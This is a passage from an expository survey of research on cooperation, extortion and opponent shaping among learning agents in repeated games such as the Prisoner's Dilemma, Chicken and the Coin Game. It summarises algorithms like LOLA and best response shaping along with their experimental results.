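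Retaliating against an extortioner can benefit the reader if the extortioner is able to change its policy. In Press and Dyson's example, a reader that refuses extortion by always defecting loses 0.91 points a round compared with giving in, while the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner then switches to fair cooperation, the reader gets 1.09 points a round more than it would by giving in. Refusing for 100 rounds therefore leaves the reader better off if at least 84 rounds of fair cooperation follow. If the extortioner's policy is frozen, refusing never benefits the reader.

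An agent is best protected when the extortioner knows in advance that the agent will refuse to give in. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, an extortioner earns 1 a round in the long run with any extortion factor above 1, but 3 if it plays tit-for-tat itself. *Outlearning extortioners* argues more generally that strategies that resist extortion can foster fairness and cooperation. Retaliation is less effective if the extortioner also benefits from being ahead, because it then loses more by conceding. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports this pattern in experiments with people.

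*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents LAFF, a learning algorithm designed to adapt to its opponent without being exploited. Regret is how far a player's total payoff falls short of a benchmark. LAFF's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against several classes of opponent, with a different benchmark for each class. An opponent that tries to exploit LAFF has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it falls further short of its benchmark the longer it continues.

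In Chicken, a reader could publish a rule that it will swerve if the other driver's policy is to swerve, and go straight with probability s if the other driver's policy is never to swerve. Never swerving then earns the other driver 3 − 8s, compared with 2 for swerving, so s = 1/8 is enough to remove the advantage. If the other driver still never swerves, because it has already committed or can't read the rule, the reader averages 0.25 points instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving.

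## Do learning agents reach cooperation by reading one another?

Learning agents may never find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains by slightly increasing its defection unless the other agent responds by increasing its own at least a third as much. Networks with random weights hardly react to an embedding or a similarity score, so two agents that start with random weights and adjust them in small steps to increase their payoffs both learn to defect.

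*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes this as a bootstrapping problem. Cooperating with similar agents and defecting against different ones is the best response to a partner that does the same, but the best response to nearly any other partner is to defect. An agent that switched to this policy on its own would benefit only if its partner later changed too, but an ordinary learner computes its updates as if its partner's policy were fixed.

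### Starting close to cooperation

One solution is to train the agents to cooperate with copies of themselves before they meet. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tests this in a game where cooperating is itself hard to learn. Each agent's action is a function, and its payoff depends on how close both agents' functions are to a cooperative target and a defecting one. Each agent gets −1 if both match the cooperative target and −5 if both match the defecting target. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. Each agent also receives a noisy measure of how much the two agents' networks differ in their outputs on random inputs. The agents take turns training, each while the other's network is fixed.

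Without pretraining, the agents averaged −5.26 over 26 runs, and in every run at least one of them ended below −5. (Payoffs can fall below −5 because the networks match the defecting target only roughly.)

In pretraining, each network learns to maximise the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and a network with random weights. Cooperating earns a higher payoff against the copy, because the copy does whatever the agent does, but defecting earns more against the random network, which doesn't react. In all 28 runs with pretraining, the network learned to cooperate when the perceived difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew.

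The pretrained agents then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, about 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. Payoffs varied widely between runs, and the lowest among the successful runs was −4.85, barely better than mutual defection. Within a run, the two agents' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

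Learners that start close enough to a cooperative equilibrium can therefore stay near one. But they didn't discover cooperation through self-interest, because the pretraining rewarded them for cooperating with copies of themselves. They cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly lost part of that cooperation when they began to train against each other. A likely reason is that a random network is easy to tell from a copy, so pretraining doesn't teach an agent to react sharply to a partner slightly different from itself. Its reaction may be too weak to deter small increases in defection.

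### Anticipating the other agent's next update

Another solution is to change what each agent's update takes into account. Let V_A be agent A's expected payoff, and θ_A and θ_B the two agents' parameters. An ordinary learner changes θ_A to raise V_A while treating θ_B as fixed. An algorithm from 2018 called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) instead raises

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∇V_B)

where ∇V_B is the direction in which agent B would change its own parameters to earn more, and η is the size of the step that A expects B to take. That direction depends on θ_A, so A can gain by changing what B learns. If A becomes more willing to return cooperation, B has a reason to cooperate, and A's update now counts that benefit.

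*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) applied LOLA to single-round games between agents that can predict each other. Each agent either acts independently or predicts the other's move towards it and responds to that prediction. Since the other agent may also be predicting, each must act independently at least one time in a thousand, so that the chain of predictions ends. Four probabilities describe a policy: how often the agent predicts, and how often it cooperates when it acts independently, when it predicts cooperation and when it predicts defection. An agent sees only one predicted move, but that move already reflects how the other agent responds to the agent making the prediction.

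The payoffs were ten times those of the running example, so mutual cooperation gave each agent 30. Ordinary learners ended up always defecting. LOLA learners almost always reached mutual cooperation when η was about three times the actual learning rate. When η equaled the actual learning rate, the higher-scoring agent in each pair averaged 29.2 after 1,000 steps and the other averaged 28.7.

Hutter also started ordinary learners close to full reciprocity, with a 95% chance of cooperating after predicted cooperation and a 5% chance after predicted defection. They cooperated at first but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than reciprocating, because it avoids chains of retaliation. Ordinary learners therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, which gives their partners a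 reason to defect. LOLA learners with the same starting probabilities were still cooperating after 1,000 steps.

LOLA was less successful in Chicken. Hutter's payoffs were 30 each if both swerve, 40 and 0 if only one goes straight, and −30 each if neither swerves. Among ordinary learners, one always went straight and the other always swerved. Two LOLA learners with the same moderate η usually both swerved, but unequal values of η let one exploit the other:

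| η of the two learners | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 33.0 and 9.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 39.4 and 1.0 |
| 1 and 10 | 40.0 and 0.0 |

Expecting larger steps from the opponent helped only up to a point. When η was large and the update was approximate, each learner expected the other to give way, and both could end up going straight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner with η = 3 gained no such advantage over one with η = 1.

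A LOLA learner needs the other agent's parameters and payoffs, which is much more than an embedding provides.

### Training against a detective

LOLA looks only one or a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that optimises for longer may still exploit the resulting policy. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an agent against a reader, called the detective, that responds to the agent's whole policy at once. The detective learns to approximate the best response to many different agents, including earlier versions of the one in training.

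The detective builds its embedding from simulated play. From the current state of the game, it tries each action it could take, acts at random afterwards, and lets the agent follow its policy for a few steps. The vector lists the detective's average return after each action:

z = [δ(A₁), …, δ(Aₖ)]

Like a policy fingerprint, this vector comes from test queries, but these start from the two players' current situation. If grabbing something from the agent has a high δ, the agent probably doesn't retaliate.

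The agent then adjusts its weights in the direction

E[R Σ (∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ))]

where R is the agent's return, aₜ and bₜ are the agent's and the detective's actions at step t, and π₁ and π₂ are their policies. The first term is the ordinary one, which makes the agent's own actions more likely if high returns follow. The second term exists because the detective's choices depend on π₁. It moves the agent towards policies that lead the detective to act in the agent's favour, so the agent learns from the effects of being read.

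The agent learned tit-for-tat in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the detective searched all its possible sequences of moves. The larger test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a small grid. Each agent gains from taking any coin, but loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The table compares the method with POLA, a refinement of LOLA.

| Opponent | Best response shaping | POLA | Always cooperate |
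|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| A copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Aghajohari and colleagues also used a search algorithm to approximate the best response to each agent. The approximate best response always cooperated with the agent trained against the detective, but sometimes defected against POLA because that earned more. When the two kinds of agent played each other, the detective-trained agent defected in the next round 84% of the time after it had cooperated and POLA had defected. POLA did so 31% of the time when the roles were reversed.

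But the agent trained by playing copies of itself as well as with the detective. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this self-play is equivalent to having the two players share their rewards. Agents trained without self-play became exploitative. In the short Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected in the first round and then copied the other player, and when returns were calculated exactly, they learned an extortion strategy. In the Coin Game, they earned a high return against the search algorithm, which earned much less than before, and they did not cooperate with their own copies.

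Learning to be read taught agents to make defection unprofitable, but also to demand more than an equal share from a reader that always gives its best response. Copies cooperated because they shared rewards.

### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Shared rewards may not be necessary if the agents also try to extort one another. *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied groups with two kinds of agent. Naive learners see only the current game and update their weights after each batch of games. Learning-aware agents, which are opponent shapers, see a long series of games and update only at the end of it. They do not need access to the other agent's weights or learning rule.

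Against naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents became extortioners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. The arithmetic of extortion suggests why. If both players demand an extortion factor of 3, their average scores x and y must satisfy

x − 1 = 3(y − 1) and y − 1 = 3(x − 1)

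which is possible only if both equal 1, the payoff for mutual defection. But each extortioner also rewards the other for cooperating more. Since each earns nothing from its own demands, it does better by giving in, and training moves both towards cooperation.

Agents that train together from the start reach cooperation only if the group includes naive learners. Playing against naive learners rewards extortion, which leads the learning-aware agents away from mutual defection. Playing against each other then turns their extortion into cooperation. In a group with only learning-aware agents, everyone defected, because no agent could observe another learning and so discover that conditional cooperation changes what others do.

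Meulemans and colleagues also use this to explain LOLA. With a few look-ahead steps, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is itself trying to shape the learner, and the two learners cooperate. With many steps, the imagined opponent becomes a naive learner, and both LOLA learners become extortioners and earn little. This might also explain why Hutter's learners cooperated less reliably when η was far above the actual learning rate.

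The same pattern appeared when the agents were sequence models, networks that process a long history of play, and had to infer which kind of partner they faced. But the mixed group alone was not enough to produce cooperation, since the same network in the same group ended up defecting when it trained with an earlier algorithm that gave too much weight to the current game relative to later ones.

### Inferring the other agent during play

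*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same agent can be both a naive learner and one that shapes others. Through in-context inference, a sequence model can work out its opponent's policy from the current game and adjust its play without changing its weights. It then behaves like a naive learner within each game, and can learn to shape others through slower changes to its weights.

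The game is a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each player earns 1 point per round from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Each learner plays half of its games against another learner and half against a random agent that remembers one round, with each entry of its five-number vector drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns more in the long run than always defecting against only about 7% of such agents, so learners can learn little about reciprocity directly from them.

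The learners receive no label or description of the opponent. Each has a recurrent network whose hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers, summarises the game so far. This vector is in effect an embedding inferred from play, although it is not separately trained to describe the opponent.

Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was a standard method called A2C. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward, and then chooses actions with probability

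π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) exp(β Q(x, a))

where x is the history, p is the network's prediction of its own next action, and Q is the return it expects after simulating the next 15 rounds. The constant β controls how far the agent departs from its predicted behaviour. The network retrains on the games that result, and the process repeats 30 times.

With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed explanation one step at a time:

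- A learner that had trained only against random agents could identify various fixed strategies within a game and move to the best response.
- They froze this learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points a round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C. An extortioner can get at most 1.5 from a player that responds optimally.
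- Two of these extortioners then trained against each other. With predictive policy improvement they became cooperative. With A2C they first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back to mutual defection.

The first extortioner took the larger share but earned slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The second played irregularly, so it may have found a more complicated way to exploit its opponent.

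The full training pool showed signs of the same process. Early in training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against random agents that didn't reciprocate. Playing the random agents keeps in-context adaptation useful, and this adaptation makes a learner open to influence. A2C was also more stable here than when two extortioners trained alone, so the random agents may help maintain cooperation as well as start it.

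### What happened when the agents were told whom they faced

Weis and colleagues also ran a version in which each learner received a vector about its opponent before the game. For a random agent, the vector was complete:

z = (log π(a | o)) for both actions a and all five situations o

For another learner, it was ten zeros. The learners ended in mutual defection, both with the random agents in the pool and after Weis and colleagues removed them.

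The learners never received an embedding of one another, so this result doesn't show that embeddings prevent cooperation. The zeros only marked the opponent as a learner. No random agent could have that vector, since a log-probability of zero means certainty, and an agent can't be certain both to cooperate and to defect. Each network could therefore learn separate ways of playing against random agents and against learners. Its games against learners then closely resembled training without any random agents, which also leads to defection.

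The experiment shows that a diverse pool of opponents isn't enough to produce cooperation if agents can tell in advance which kind of opponent they face. A learner given a full description of each random agent had no need to infer anything during play, so it didn't adapt to its opponent as they played. Other learners therefore had little to extort, and cooperation couldn't develop from extortion. The result supports Weis and colleagues' account of how cooperation arose in their main experiment.

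It does not test whether mutual reading could sustain cooperation, because a learner's vector stayed at zero whatever policy it adopted, which made every change to its policy undetectable.

The experiment also introduced descriptions of the random agents and labels for the learners at the same time. A version with only a one-bit label would show whether the label alone causes defection. To test embeddings of learners, each learner could receive the other's answers to a set of test histories, recomputed as training changes the policy. I don't expect this to produce cooperation automatically. Untrained learners don't reciprocate, so each learner would at first have a reason to defect after reading the other's vector, and the bootstrapping problem would return.

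### Names and records in a larger population

Labels also reduced cooperation among 32 agents in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026). Each agent chose a partner, saw that partner's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the settings, it also saw a label, which was the partner's index number written as five binary digits.

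Without index numbers, the final level of cooperation did not differ significantly whether agents saw 1, 5 or 10 past actions. With index numbers, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions when agents saw only one past action. It stayed above 50% when they saw 5 or 10, which was no longer clearly different from the results without index numbers.

Son and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much defectors and cooperators have to learn. An index number contains no information about behaviour, so an agent has to learn separately how to treat each partner. Other agents rarely choose a defector as a partner, so a defector mainly has to learn whom to exploit. A cooperator is chosen by many agents and has to learn to retaliate against each defector. An embedding that placed similar policies close together might avoid this problem, because a response learned against one defector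 would carry over to others, but their study doesn't test this.

Longer records also delayed cooperation, which spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past action but took about 100,000 to peak when they saw 5 or 10. Agents that retaliate have more defections on their records than unconditional cooperators do, a difference that a single cooperative action doesn't reveal. With longer records, defectors could pick out the unconditional cooperators and exploit them. Cooperation recovered once most of the exploited agents had learned to retaliate.

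### Adding punishment to a cooperative reader

In these experiments, the agents had to learn reciprocity. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, build it in. Their agent infers a vector z from the other player's behaviour and uses it to predict the response, γ, to each action it might take. It then values its own action a, when the other player chooses b, as

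Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, γ(a, s, z), a)

Q is the agent's estimate of its own future reward in state s. The second term swaps the roles to estimate what the agent would earn in the other player's position. The agent therefore gives weight α to the other player's reward without observing it.

In a single round with the running example's payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and adds 3α through the second term. If the predicted response doesn't depend on the agent's own move, the agent cooperates whenever α is above 1/3, even when z indicates that the other agent is certain to defect. Against PPO, a standard learning algorithm, this purely cooperative agent earned 0.7 points a round while PPO earned 3.7.

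Morri and colleagues therefore added a second policy, which subtracts the other player's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of the reward it has lost through the other player's moves, compared with what it expects from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the second policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation. With this rule, the agent and a PPO agent together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points a round, whereas two PPO agents earned 2. The result was the same whether the switching agent had finished training beforehand or learned alongside the PPO agent.

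PPO is an ordinary learner, so it can learn to cooperate if its partner makes defection unprofitable. But this is weak evidence for the value of the embedding, z. The term that contains z doesn't depend on the other player's move, so it cancels when the agent compares that move with the expected one. The embedding helps shape the policies during training, but the decision to punish depends on observed moves, much as it does in tit-for-tat.

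Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which agents earn points by picking apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no points. Each agent can also freeze the other for a few steps. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14, PPO with the switching agent earned 16, and PPO with the purely cooperative agent earned 18. The variation between runs was as large as these differences. The switching agent got PPO to clean somewhat more, but it also froze PPO more often, and a frozen agent can't clean or pick apples.
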